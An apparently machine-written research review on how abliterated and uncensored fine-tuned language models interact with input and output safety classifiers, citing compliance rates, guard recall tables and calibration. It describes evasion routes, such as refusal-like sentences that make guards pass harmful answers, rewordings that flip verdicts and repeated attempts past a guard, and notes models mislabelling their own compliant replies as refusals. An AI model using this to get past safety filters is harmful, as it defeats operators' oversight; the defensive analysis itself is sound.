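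These figures probably overstate the shift behind an input classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues generated their questions with a language model and then used Llama Guard to discard the ones it labelled safe, so a Llama Guard in front of the generator would have stopped the questions that remained. An aligned model more often answers the requests that get past an input classifier. By the earlier estimate for Karne's indirect requests behind Llama Guard 3, stripping the generator would less than double the number of harmful answers that reach the output classifier.

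How developers build safety into a model also affects how many refusals survive. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with and without abliteration, applied to the activations while the model ran rather than to its weights. Each of the 20 systems answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Six of the models were versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose developers had changed the pretraining data step by step: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful content, and adding dialogues with refusals. The version with all four measures still refused most harmful prompts after abliteration, while the versions with only filtering or rewriting lost many of their refusals. All of them still rarely refused harmless prompts.

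The effect on refusals depends heavily on the edit. Qwen3 14B lost no refusals when Agnihotri and colleagues edited it, whereas Orr's abliterated Qwen3 8B complied with 109 of 110 requests. The models differ in size, but the method is a more likely reason. Agnihotri and colleagues used the main axis of variation in the activations at one chosen layer, and Orr used a tool that searches over many settings.

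Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, published on Hugging Face in August 2026, compares Google's Gemma 4 12B with ten abliterated versions and two fine-tuned ones on 400 harmful requests. It is one person's work and has had no formal review, but it reports its failed runs and corrections in unusual detail. A language model judged every reply. The original complied with 21% of the requests and the abliterated versions with 46% to 90%. On the 56 chemical and biological requests, one abliterated version complied with 18% and another with 100%. An operator who knows only that a model is "abliterated" therefore can't predict how often it will give harmful answers or which harms they will concern.

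### Warnings in front of compliant answers

Orr noticed warnings such as "this is dangerous" or "for educational purposes only" in front of compliant answers. He concluded that recognising harm and refusing to cause it are separate functions in these models, and that abliteration removes only the refusal. He did not count the answers with such warnings.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) gives a rough count of how often abliterated models add a disclaimer but still respond. Young tested four abliteration tools on 16 models and detected refusals by searching for terms such as "sorry", "i cannot", "illegal" and "unethical", regardless of what the rest of the answer said. To check this method, he took 900 answers to harmful prompts from six abliterated models and ran a second classifier trained to tell refusals from disclaimers. The keyword search classed 72.2%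 of these answers as non-refusals, while the classifier classed 95.7% that way. Most of the difference came from answers that contained a disclaimer but still responded.

Between 12% and 37% of each model's answers were of this kind, about 21% on average. The extreme case was Qwen2.5 7B, where the keyword search counted half the answers as refusals and the classifier counted none. Across all six models, the classifier counted only 11% of the keyword search's refusals as refusals. No person labelled these answers, so the true share of disclaimers could be different. The classifier also counts caveats about the model's abilities as disclaimers.

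Agnihotri and colleagues compared automatic judges of refusal with two human annotators. A text-matching rule overcounted refusals because it matched standard disclaimers in answers that complied. Small open models used as judges often missed refusals that were indirect or came with partial help. The answers that were hard to classify opened with a caution and then gave substantive guidance, redirected the user in policy language without explicitly refusing, or gave general safety advice. ChatGPT-5 agreed best with the annotators, with a correlation of 0.98, but that figure comes from only ten prompts per system.

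Some of the models also judged whether their own answers were refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all their answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including answers that ChatGPT-5 had marked as compliant. An operator who used the generator as its own output classifier to save money would run into this problem.

### Vague, wrong and empty answers

Removing refusals doesn't add knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, so a model could not avoid a question by refusing. Llama 3.2 1B got 57% of the biology questions right before abliteration and 56% after, while Llama 3.1 8B got 73% before and 74% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A small stripped model will therefore answer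 questions it used to refuse, but its answers will often be wrong.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance, which on biology gives about 0.38 for the abliterated 1B model and 0.73 for the abliterated 8B model. They warn that this overestimates the danger if models know less about harmful questions than about the harmless ones in the test. Factual errors probably don't make a leak easier or harder for the output classifier to catch, because a guard that reads only text cannot test whether a recipe works. They do reduce the harm that the leak causes.

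Vague answers affect the guard because it is unclear how to label them. Agnihotri and colleagues count any attempt to help, even a partial one, as a non-refusal. Orr counts partial answers as refusals, and the Gemma comparison does the same for answers that mention the topic but don't provide what the user requested. An operator who trains or tests a guard has to choose between such rules, and that choice changes the measured base rate of harmful answers.

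The Gemma comparison also shows answers failing for reasons other than refusal. A quarter of its requests ask for copyrighted text, such as lyrics, and the judge counted an answer as compliant only if it contained real lines from the work. The original Gemma complied with 56 of these 100 requests. Six of the ten abliterated versions complied with fewer, the lowest with 24, although abliteration should only have made them refuse less. Most likely, they got the text wrong or got stuck in loops, and the judge counted invented lines as a refusal.

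Gemma 4 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and some edits make it run out of space before it finishes. The version with the highest compliance did this on 24% of ordinary school maths problems, against 8% for the original. On the harmful requests, 80 of its 400 replies were empty, but the judge counted only 41 of the 400 as refusals. It therefore counted at least 39 empty replies as compliant, presumably because it also read the reasoning and found harmful material there. If a service shows users the reasoning, the output classifier has to read it too. If the service hides the reasoning, those empty replies give users nothing harmful, and the 90% compliance rate overstates what they would get.

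### KL divergence and its limits

Developers of abliteration tools usually measure side effects with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Given a prompt, the original model assigns a probability P(i) to each token i (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the edited model assigns Q(i). The divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

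The KL divergence between the original and edited models is zero if they make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose the original gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. If the edited model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If it gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37.

Young calculated this divergence for the first token of the answer to each of 100 harmless prompts and averaged the results. He regards values below 0.1 as excellent and values above 1 as a significant shift. He used one tool, Heretic, on eight models, and the averages ranged from 0.043 for DeepSeek 7B to 1.646 for Qwen2.5 7B. Heretic searches many settings for one that combines few refusals with a low divergence, so low values are partly a result of that search.

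In Young's data, models with a higher divergence also kept more refusals, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation depends heavily on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and StableLM 2 12B, which had by far the highest divergences and the most refusals by the keyword count. When Young checked Qwen2.5 7B with the second classifier, on a different set of prompts, all of its apparent refusals turned out to be something else. The correlation may therefore partly reflect disclaimers that the keyword count treated as refusals. If it holds, the least disturbed models are also the most thoroughly stripped, which would be useful to an operator.

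The Gemma comparison showed no such pattern among different edits of one model. One version had an average divergence of 0.064 and complied with 72.5% of the harmful requests, another had 0.843 and complied with 89.8%, and a third had 2.279 and complied with 67.0%. The second version's median prompt had a divergence of only 0.084, so a few prompts accounted for most of its average.

Divergence is only a rough guide even to changes in a model's ordinary abilities. Young found that Heretic lowered Yi 1.5 9B's score on school maths problems from 70.9% to 52.1%, although the divergence was a moderate 0.248. Another tool, DECCP, left the same model's score unchanged within the margin of error.

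KL divergence is a poor guide to what an output classifier will receive, because these measurements all use harmless prompts and cover only the first token of each answer. An edit could change every answer about explosives without affecting answers about cooking. Measuring the divergence on harmful prompts would not help much either. The original model would mostly refuse and the stripped one would mostly comply, so the divergence would be large whatever the harmful answers looked like. A better comparison would be with an aligned model that has been jailbroken into giving harmful answers, meaning that someone got around its refusals without removing them.

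### Do stripped models write like jailbroken ones?

If stripped and jailbroken models write the same kind of harmful text, guards trained on answers from jailbroken models should also work on stripped ones, and only the base rate would need correcting. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's ability to produce those answers. They then zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

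The harmfulness of the answers dropped sharply whether the researchers started the model's answer with a few compliant words (a jailbreak called prefilling), abliterated the model, or did both. The harmfulness score measured how specific and relevant the help was, as well as how willing the model was to give it. Weights found with one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

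Abliterated and jailbroken models seem to produce harmful answers in much the same way, since the same few weights support those answers in both cases. The main body of the text is plausibly similar too, but Orgad and colleagues compared harmfulness scores, not wording, and they note that the weights are necessary for the behaviour without being the whole mechanism. The openings probably differ, because with prefilling the attacker writes a compliant opening, while an abliterated model generates its own. Judging by Young's counts, that opening is often a disclaimer.

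The study also fits Orr's view that recognising harm and refusing are separate. Models without the weights for harmful answers could still detect harmful requests and explain the danger, and models that could no longer refuse could still produce harmful answers. A model that recognises harm but cannot refuse might well warn the user and then answer anyway.

Uncensored fine-tunes may differ from abliterated models. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for harmful answers were much easier to separate from the rest in aligned models than in models that had only been pretrained. In a series of checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3, the separation began to hold up without refusals only when the developers started training the model to prefer aligned answers over misaligned ones. An abliterated model has been through that training, while a fine-tune made directly from a base model on data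 without refusals has not. It is an open question whether this difference shows in the text, since models with different internal organisation can produce the same sentences.

### Abliterated models and uncensored fine-tunes

In the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, abliteration changed the quality rating on harmless questions by two points or less for every model except Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost five. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered it by 5 to 23 points, with the smallest losses mostly in larger models. The fine-tuned models also complied less often than the abliterated ones. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuning lowered compliance on biology from 74% to 51%. The two kinds of model scored almost the same on the multiple-choice questions, so the loss in quality shows up mainly when a model has to write.

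The training examples may explain some of this. Dombrowski and colleagues print three of their 51 harmful examples, and in all three the answer cheerfully agrees to help, offers little or nothing specific and ends by asking for more details. A model that learns this style would give willing but vague answers, which score lower on StrongREJECT. An abliterated model has no new examples to imitate, so apart from the missing refusals it should keep the original model's style. Llama Guard's English training data contained answers by Llama 2 and Llama 3, so an abliterated Llama's answers would be more like that data than those of a Llama fine-tuned on someone else's answers. This is an inference from how the developers made these models, and a careful fine-tune on varied data might behave differently.

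Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, its compliance with biology requests still rose from 0% to 86%. An operator who adapts an aligned model to customer service could therefore partly strip it and need a guard without knowing it.

Fine-tuning allows more control over what a model will answer. One of the two fine-tuned versions in the Gemma comparison complied with 24 of 67 cybercrime requests, up from 7, but with only 2 of the 56 chemical and biological ones. The other complied with 79.5% of all requests and lost no more than 3.6 points on any benchmark. The developer trained both versions to imitate the predictions of an abliterated teacher, so fine-tuning and abliteration are not always separate methods.

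None of these studies ran a guard over the answers, so none measures how the text shift affects an output classifier. Their graders, which score harmfulness or detect refusals, can show that an answer has a disclaimer or lacks detail, but not whether Llama Guard or WildGuard would still flag it. A direct test would put the same harmful requests to an abliterated, a fine-tuned and a jailbroken version of one model, keep only the answers that human annotators judged equally harmful, and compare a guard's recall on the three sets at a fixed threshold. Any difference in recall would have to come from the text, because recall does not depend on how many of the answers are harmful.

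## Why output classifiers misjudge unfamiliar answers

Developers train an output classifier on pairs of a request and an answer, each with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier learns whatever features of the text go together with the labels, including some that don't indicate harm and only reflect how the developers collected the pairs. Those features can mislead the classifier when a different model writes the answers. Researchers have measured this mostly on ordinary models and on mixed collections of answers, so the implications for a model whose safety training has been removed are partly inferred.

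### Whose answers the guards learned from

Meta built the first Llama Guard on the answers of a single model (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). An unreleased Llama model wrote answers, some cooperative and some refusing, to opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. Meta's red team then labelled each request and each answer separately. It labelled 7,447 of the 13,997 answers harmful but only 6,769 of the requests, so in at least 678 cases the model gave a harmful answer to a request that the red team considered harmless.

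NVIDIA's Aegis guards were trained on answers from a different model, the open-weight Mistral, which wrote the answers for a collection of 26,541 examples, according to *AEGIS* (2024). Twelve annotators labelled whole dialogues instead of separate answers, and they agreed about 74% of the time. Labelling whole dialogues gives a guard less training signal for telling a refusal of a harmful request from an answer that provides instructions.

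WildGuard's training data came from a much wider mix of models. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) sent their requests to eight models, adding an instruction either to refuse or to comply. Three were Dolphin models, which are uncensored fine-tunes of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. WildGuard was therefore trained partly on answers from models whose safety training had been removed, though not from abliterated ones.

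GPT-4 labelled these answers, and Rao and colleagues checked 500 of its labels against human annotators. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 92% of the labels for requests, 95% of those for whether an answer was a refusal, and only 82% of those for whether an answer was harmful. People also disagreed with one another most about harmful answers. On the human-labelled test set, Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.50 for harmful answers, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.72 for refusals. The labels for harmful answers, which an output classifier has to predict, are therefore the least reliable of the three.

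An early version of WildGuard often mislabelled answers that comply but add a caveat or a warning. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more such answers to train the guard to tell compliance from refusal. Most of these respond to harmless requests, many of which only sound dangerous, so they probably taught the guard little about warnings that precede harmful instructions, such as the disclaimers Orr and Young found in stripped models' answers.

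*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on aligned models, uses classifiers to count successful attacks. Its developers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reproduce GPT-4's classifications of answers from a varied set of models. In each round, they added the answers that the two models classified differently to the training data and trained again from the public version of Llama 2.

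*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of building training datasets for guards, in which developers take harmless answers from aligned models and harmful ones from unaligned models. A guard could then learn to treat the writing style of each group as a sign of safety or harm. If so, an abliterated model would be a difficult case, because it gives harmful answers in a style close to that of aligned models. This is conjecture, and it should apply less to WildGuard, since Rao and colleagues asked every model for both harmless and harmful answers.

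### One guard, ten generators

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a guard's performance depends on which model wrote the answers. The researchers ran nine guards on HarmBench's human-labelled validation set, which contains answers to jailbreak attempts, and split the results by generator. Ten generators had enough answers to compare, from 33 for Zephyr to 69 for Llama 2.

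They used two measures, F1 and the expected calibration error. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The expected calibration error indicates whether a guard's confidence in its verdicts is justified. Liu and colleagues sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

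Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total number of verdicts. If a guard is 95% confident about 40 answers and right about 30 of them, its confidence in that bin is 20 percentage points too high.

The table gives F1 and then calibration error, both in percent, for five of the guards and four of the generators.

| Guard | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
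| Llama Guard | 44.4 / 10.5 | 64.0 / 28.0 | 66.7 / 23.0 | 72.7 / 38.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 / 27.4 | 83.3 / 20.5 | 82.4 / 17.1 | 87.7 / 23.1 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive version) | 31.2 / 40.8 | 63.3 / 34.0 | 66.7 / 27.1 | 89.3 / 30.9 |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | 80.0 / 12.8 | 92.3 / 16.6 | 100.0 / 3.0 | 94.5 / 19.9 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 / 17.0 | 89.9 / 11.2 | 91.3 / 9.2 | 94.5 / 21.3 |

Across the ten generators, the F1 of the defensive Aegis Guard ranged from 31% to 89%, while WildGuard's stayed between 80% and 95%. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalise better when their training answers come from several models. The comparison favours the HarmBench classifiers because their developers had validated them on the same test set. Similarity between training and test answers does not explain everything, since Llama Guard was trained on a Llama model's answers but scored lower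 on Llama 2 than on any other generator.

All nine guards had a higher F1 on Zephyr, a model with little safety training, than on Llama 2, which has a great deal. It would be easy to conclude that guards work better around a generator that seldom refuses. But F1 depends on the share of harmful answers as well as on the guard. Writing s for that share, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

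F1 = 2sr / (sr + s + (1 − s)f)

Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, the guard's F1 is 59%. If 70% are harmful, its F1 is 87%, even though it judges each kind of answer just as accurately. Llama Guard 3 showed almost exactly this difference in F1 between Llama 2 and Zephyr.

Liu and colleagues report how many answers each generator contributed but not how many were harmful, so the table cannot isolate the effect of weaker safety training, let alone of removing it. The samples are also small. If ten of Llama 2's answers were harmful and a guard caught eight with two false alarms, catching one more would raise its F1 from 80% to 86%. The calibration results are mixed, with five of the nine guards worse calibrated on Zephyr than on Llama 2 and four better.

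Lowering the threshold suits a base-rate shift, but it works well only if a guard's scores distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones, so calibration matters here. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on a set of user requests with more than 90% confidence, and they were overconfident about answers too. When such a guard wrongly passes a harmful answer, its score may be so close to "safe" that a modestly lower threshold doesn't catch it.

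These guards and generators date from 2023 and 2024. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence that the generator matters. The researchers tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 54,179 answers that eight models had written to harmful requests. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the plain request and once with harmless Wikipedia passages added to the request, as in a system that looks up documents before answering. The verdict changed in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the guard, and answers from different models affected the guards differently.

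She et al. measured consistency, not accuracy, and all eight generators were ordinary models. They inspected 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that in 64% of them, adding the passages had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A guard's consistency as an input classifier was also a poor predictor of its consistency as an output classifier. Of the five guards, gpt-oss-20b was the second most consistent on inputs and the least consistent on outputs.

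### How the request influences the verdict on the answer

A guard that judges an answer usually receives the request as well. Llama Guard uses one model to judge both requests and answers, and Inan and colleagues switch it between the two tasks by changing a few words in its instructions. Liu and colleagues tested how well this separates the tasks. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, replaced every answer with a blank space and had three generations of Llama Guard judge the answers.

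The Llama Guard classifiers' verdicts on an answer depended heavily on the request. A blank answer is harmless whatever the user asked, but Llama Guard 3 gave it a 63% probability of being safe after a safe request and only 16% after an unsafe one. The figures were 63% and 22% for Llama Guard 2, and 62% and 29% for the first Llama Guard.

If an operator uses the same guard at both stages, the two stages probably fail together. Indirect wording that gets a request past the input classifier will also make the output classifier less likely to flag the answer. For the requests that get through, m_out in the leak formula would then be higher than the guard's average miss rate. Blunt requests make the guard more likely to flag whatever follows.

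Because the request influences the classifier's verdict, false alarms are also more likely with some stripped models. Some abliterated versions of Gemma 4 12B in the comparison on Hugging Face returned empty replies to harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 would probably flag many of these replies, although they contain nothing to block.

### Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

Feng and colleagues found a more specific, unintended flaw in the training data. They audited WildGuardMix, the source of WildGuard's training data, and GR-Train, built for the GuardReasoner family of guards. Both datasets label answers for harm and for refusal, and the audit covered only answers to harmful requests.

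| Kind of answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

In WildGuardMix, none of the 10,651 refusals is labeled harmful, and all 8,341 answers labeled harmful are compliant. A guard that ignored the content and called every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would correctly label 89% of the answers in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Training therefore strongly rewards the guard for relying on phrases that sound like refusals, called refusal cues.

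A guard that treats refusal cues as a sign of harmlessness is using a shortcut, because an answer can contain such a cue and still be harmful. To test whether guards do this, Feng and colleagues took answers that people had labelled harmful, 282 from WildGuard's test set and 394 from that of Aegis 2.0, a later NVIDIA dataset. They tested each answer with three short refusal-like sentences, inserting one at a time and leaving the harmful content unchanged. The detection failure rate is the share of all the harmful answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

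Any inserted sentence might affect a guard's judgment, so they repeated the test with three control sentences that contained no refusal. One introduced the information the user had requested, another said that the topic involved safety considerations, and the third named the capital of France. The table shows the results on WildGuard's test set with the inserted sentence at the start of the answer, as percentages of the 282 harmful answers. The last column covers only the sentence about safety.

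| Guard | Recall, answers unchanged | Lost with refusal cues | Lost with controls | Lost with safety remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
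| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

WildGuard flagged 67.4% of the unchanged answers. Adding refusal cues eliminated more than half of those detections, while adding control sentences eliminated almost none. The shortcut was generally stronger in the smaller version of a guard than in the larger one. For the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusal cues at the start of an answer reduced detection by only about two points more than the controls did. Llama Guard 3 8B lost more detections when the cue came at the end, as much as 24% of the harmful answers on the Aegis 2.0 test set, although Feng and colleagues report controls only for the start of the answer.

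The two Nemotron guards, which were trained on data from Aegis 2.0, lost hardly any more with refusal cues than with the controls. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that go beyond refusing by explaining the harm, offering other help or steering the conversation elsewhere, so refusal phrases are no longer the main mark of a safe answer in the data. The difference fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in size, base model and training method.

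The results for WildGuard also qualify the advice to train on many generators. It had the narrowest range of F1 scores across the ten generators that Liu and colleagues compared, and it was trained on outputs from three uncensored models, yet it was the guard most easily misled by a refusal cue. Training on many generators does not help with a combination of features absent from the training pairs. Rao and colleagues asked their models either to refuse or to comply, so the training data would contain few answers that do both.

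Five of the guards also label whether an answer is a refusal. When a refusal cue changed the verdict on harm, the guard also relabelled the answer as a refusal in only 19% to 66% of cases. The cue can therefore make a guard label an answer harmless while still labelling it compliant. Because the two judgements are partly separate, the flaw is easier to repair, and Feng and colleagues removed about four fifths of the failures at the start of the answer by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components.

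### What this implies for stripped models

Feng and colleagues did not test how guards respond when a generator's answers no longer include refusals, so the effect on recall and false alarms has to be inferred. Two opposing effects seem likely.

The absence of a refusal may make a guard more likely to label an answer "harmful". Among answers to harmful requests, 78% of those that did not refuse were harmful in WildGuardMix, and 88% were in GR-Train. A guard trained on this data would therefore usually be correct in training if it flagged every such answer that did not refuse. The tests with blank answers also suggest this effect, since Llama Guard 3 still leaned towards "unsafe" when the request was harmful.

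This would raise both recall and false alarms when the generator's safety training has been removed. The classifier would be most likely to wrongly flag the few safe answers that such a model still gives to harmful requests. Answers to harmless requests should be wrongly flagged less often. Rao and colleagues paired thousands of harmless requests, including some that merely resemble harmful ones, with compliant answers, so WildGuard has many examples in which a helpful answer is safe.

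Warnings might lower recall. When a stripped model opens with "this is dangerous" and then complies, its answer resembles the control sentences more than the refusal cues, because the warning doesn't refuse anything. The closest control is the remark about safety considerations, which made the nine guards miss between 0.7% and 4.6% of the harmful answers. In Young's sample, about 21% of the answers from abliterated models contained a disclaimer and still responded. If a fifth of the harmful answers opened with a warning, and the warning made a guard miss the same share of them as the control did, the guard's overall recall would fall by about one percentage point at most.

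That estimate could be too low. Young's keyword search matched apologies as well as warnings, so some of the disclaimers he counted may be closer to refusal cues. If all of them worked as refusal cues did in Feng's test, WildGuard would lose about eight points of recall. Feng and colleagues inserted three sentences one at a time and counted an answer as lost if any of them changed the verdict, which is unfavourable to WildGuard. But a real disclaimer may run to several sentences.

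For most guards, the disclaimers alone probably make little difference, and the lack of refusals may make harmful answers slightly easier to catch. WildGuard is the main exception, and how much its accuracy drops depends on how often a stripped model's disclaimers sound like refusals. An operator could estimate this with little effort by checking a few hundred answers for such disclaimers.

### When rewording changes the verdict

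A guard can also change its verdict when only the phrasing of an answer changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe. The same guard gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe at the usual threshold of 0.5.

To measure this more widely, they had a small language model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about hateful speech, and reword each answer. The same model discarded rewordings it judged to have changed the meaning. They ran six guards on the results, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. An answer counted as flipped if at least one rewording changed its label.

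How often rewording an answer flipped a guard's verdict depended on the original verdict. Rewording flipped 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, depending on the guard, and 24% to 83% of ambiguous ones, but only 0.06% to 0.8% of confident "safe" verdicts. This is bad for recall because rewording often let harmful answers through.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the rewordings did not always keep the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model that filtered the rewordings on sentence pairs with human ratings, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard for similar meaning. Stricter filtering raised this to 92% but rejected nearly all the good pairs. Several of the flip rates for confidently unsafe answers are also round numbers, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that there were few such answers. Hateful speech also differs from instructions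 for making a weapon, where the harmful content may be harder to disguise by rephrasing.

More unusual styles had a greater effect on safe answers. When Pinneri and Louizos reworded the answers as legal jargon, Shakespeare, melodrama or pirate talk, the share of confidently safe answers that flipped to unsafe rose to between 6% and 49%. People use uncensored fine-tunes for role-play and fiction, so a guard around such a model may have to classify many texts in unusual styles, and some of its false alarms will come from the style alone. An abliterated model that keeps the original model's style should cause fewer false alarms.

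Instability also matters more when the generator never refuses. A user whose answer the guard blocks can resend the request, and the generator will usually word the next answer differently. An aligned model refuses most of these further attempts too, but a stripped model gives another harmful answer each time, and the guard may miss the new wording. If a guard missed 30% of answers and its misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed in 66% of cases. Misses on the same request are surely correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it cannot be below the 30% for a single attempt.

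### Seventy percent recall with and without refusals

On the unchanged answers in Feng's test, the nine guards had an average recall of about 71%. Their false positive rates, calculated from F1 and recall, were roughly 2% to 6%. Some of the harmful answers probably came from Dolphin models, since Rao and colleagues drew the test set from the same mix of generators as the training data. The test is therefore one of the closest available measurements of how guards perform on the output of models whose safety training has been removed, although it does not separate the Dolphin answers from the rest.

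Take a recall of 70% and 100 blunt harmful requests that have already passed the input classifier. At the rates that Orr measured, an aligned model answers 6 of them and a stripped model 98. The output classifier misses 30% of the harmful answers in each case:

- aligned: 6 × 0.30 ≈ 2 harmful answers reach the user
- stripped: 98 × 0.30 ≈ 29 harmful answers reach the user

An operator who had tested the guard around the aligned model would have seen two leaks in 100 requests and might have credited the guard for a result that came mostly from the model's refusals.

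The possible changes in recall matter much less than the loss of the refusals. If disclaimers lowered the guard's recall by eight points, 37 harmful answers would get through instead of 29. If the missing refusals raised recall to 80%, about 20 would. Blunt requests may also make the guard more likely to flag the answers, so 70% could be too low for this example. But the guard would have to catch about 98% of the stripped model's harmful answers to let through only two, as with the aligned model. The best of the nine guards, Qwen3Guard 8B, caught 81%.

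## Harms that neither classifier is built to see

A guard's recall depends on what the test set's labellers counted as harmful, so even a guard with perfect recall would let some harm through. Some harms are not on any guard's list, some reach the user before the guard has classified the text, and some depend on information the guard never receives. Besides refusing, an aligned model may answer part of a question or direct someone in distress to a helpline, which a classifier that only blocks text cannot do.

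### Harms outside the category list

Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard for text and images, has 14 hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. NVIDIA's page for the model lists their definitions.

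Some categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Elections" covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, such as the date of a vote, so it excludes partisan propaganda. "Hate" covers only attacks on people for characteristics such as religion or disability, so an answer that helps someone humiliate an ex-partner may fit no category unless it involves threats, private data or defamation. No category covers flattery, emotional manipulation or most kinds of false information.

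Other developers classify different things as harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0*, by Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), describes an output classifier built on a written policy with 490 categories. Under that policy, insults and slurs are safe if they give the user no harmful help, although Llama Guard 4 would count many slurs as hate. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has categories for politically sensitive topics and unethical acts, which Llama Guard 4 lacks. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of guards and of filters for training data, found that Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.301. Qwen3Guard and a third guard, MD-Judge, agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.604. On one subset of the texts, privacy and intellectual property accounted for 68.6% of Llama Guard's flags.

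Using two guards with different lists of harms covers more, but some gaps are common to the whole field. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the tools available for open models and found that content filters cover only a subset of harms and mostly suit English-language chatbots. It listed no filter for biased or discriminatory output.

For a harm on neither guard's list, both miss rates are 1, so the leak rate equals the chance that the generator answers. Stripping therefore makes the problem worse wherever the aligned model would have refused, because neither guard catches the additional answers. How often aligned models refuse such requests is unknown. Nearly all the evidence on stripping concerns harms that guards do cover. All six of Orr's categories are on Llama Guard 4's list, as are the chemical, biological, cybercrime and copyright requests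 in the Gemma comparison. Aligned models probably seldom refuse to flatter a user, so removing refusals should have little effect on flattery.

Some newer guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a policy that the operator writes. This closes a gap once the operator has thought of the harm and can describe it. The operator also has to collect examples of that harm and measure recall on them, because the published figures cover only the harms in the benchmarks.

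### Harm that begins partway through an answer

Most output classifiers judge a finished answer. Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, so the user may have read all of it before the classifier has scored it. The operator can hold each answer back until the classifier has finished, which makes users wait, or use a classifier that scores the answer as it is written.

HaloGuard 2.0 is a guard of the second kind. It has 0.8 billion parameters and reads the request followed by the answer. After each token t of the answer, it estimates

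p_t = P(unsafe | request, first t tokens of the answer)

The underlying language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point. A small added layer turns that state into a probability, and the guard never has to reread the answer. On one data-centre graphics processor, checking 64 answers at once took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer.

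The guard stops the answer at the first token where either of two conditions holds:

- p_t is at least 0.975;
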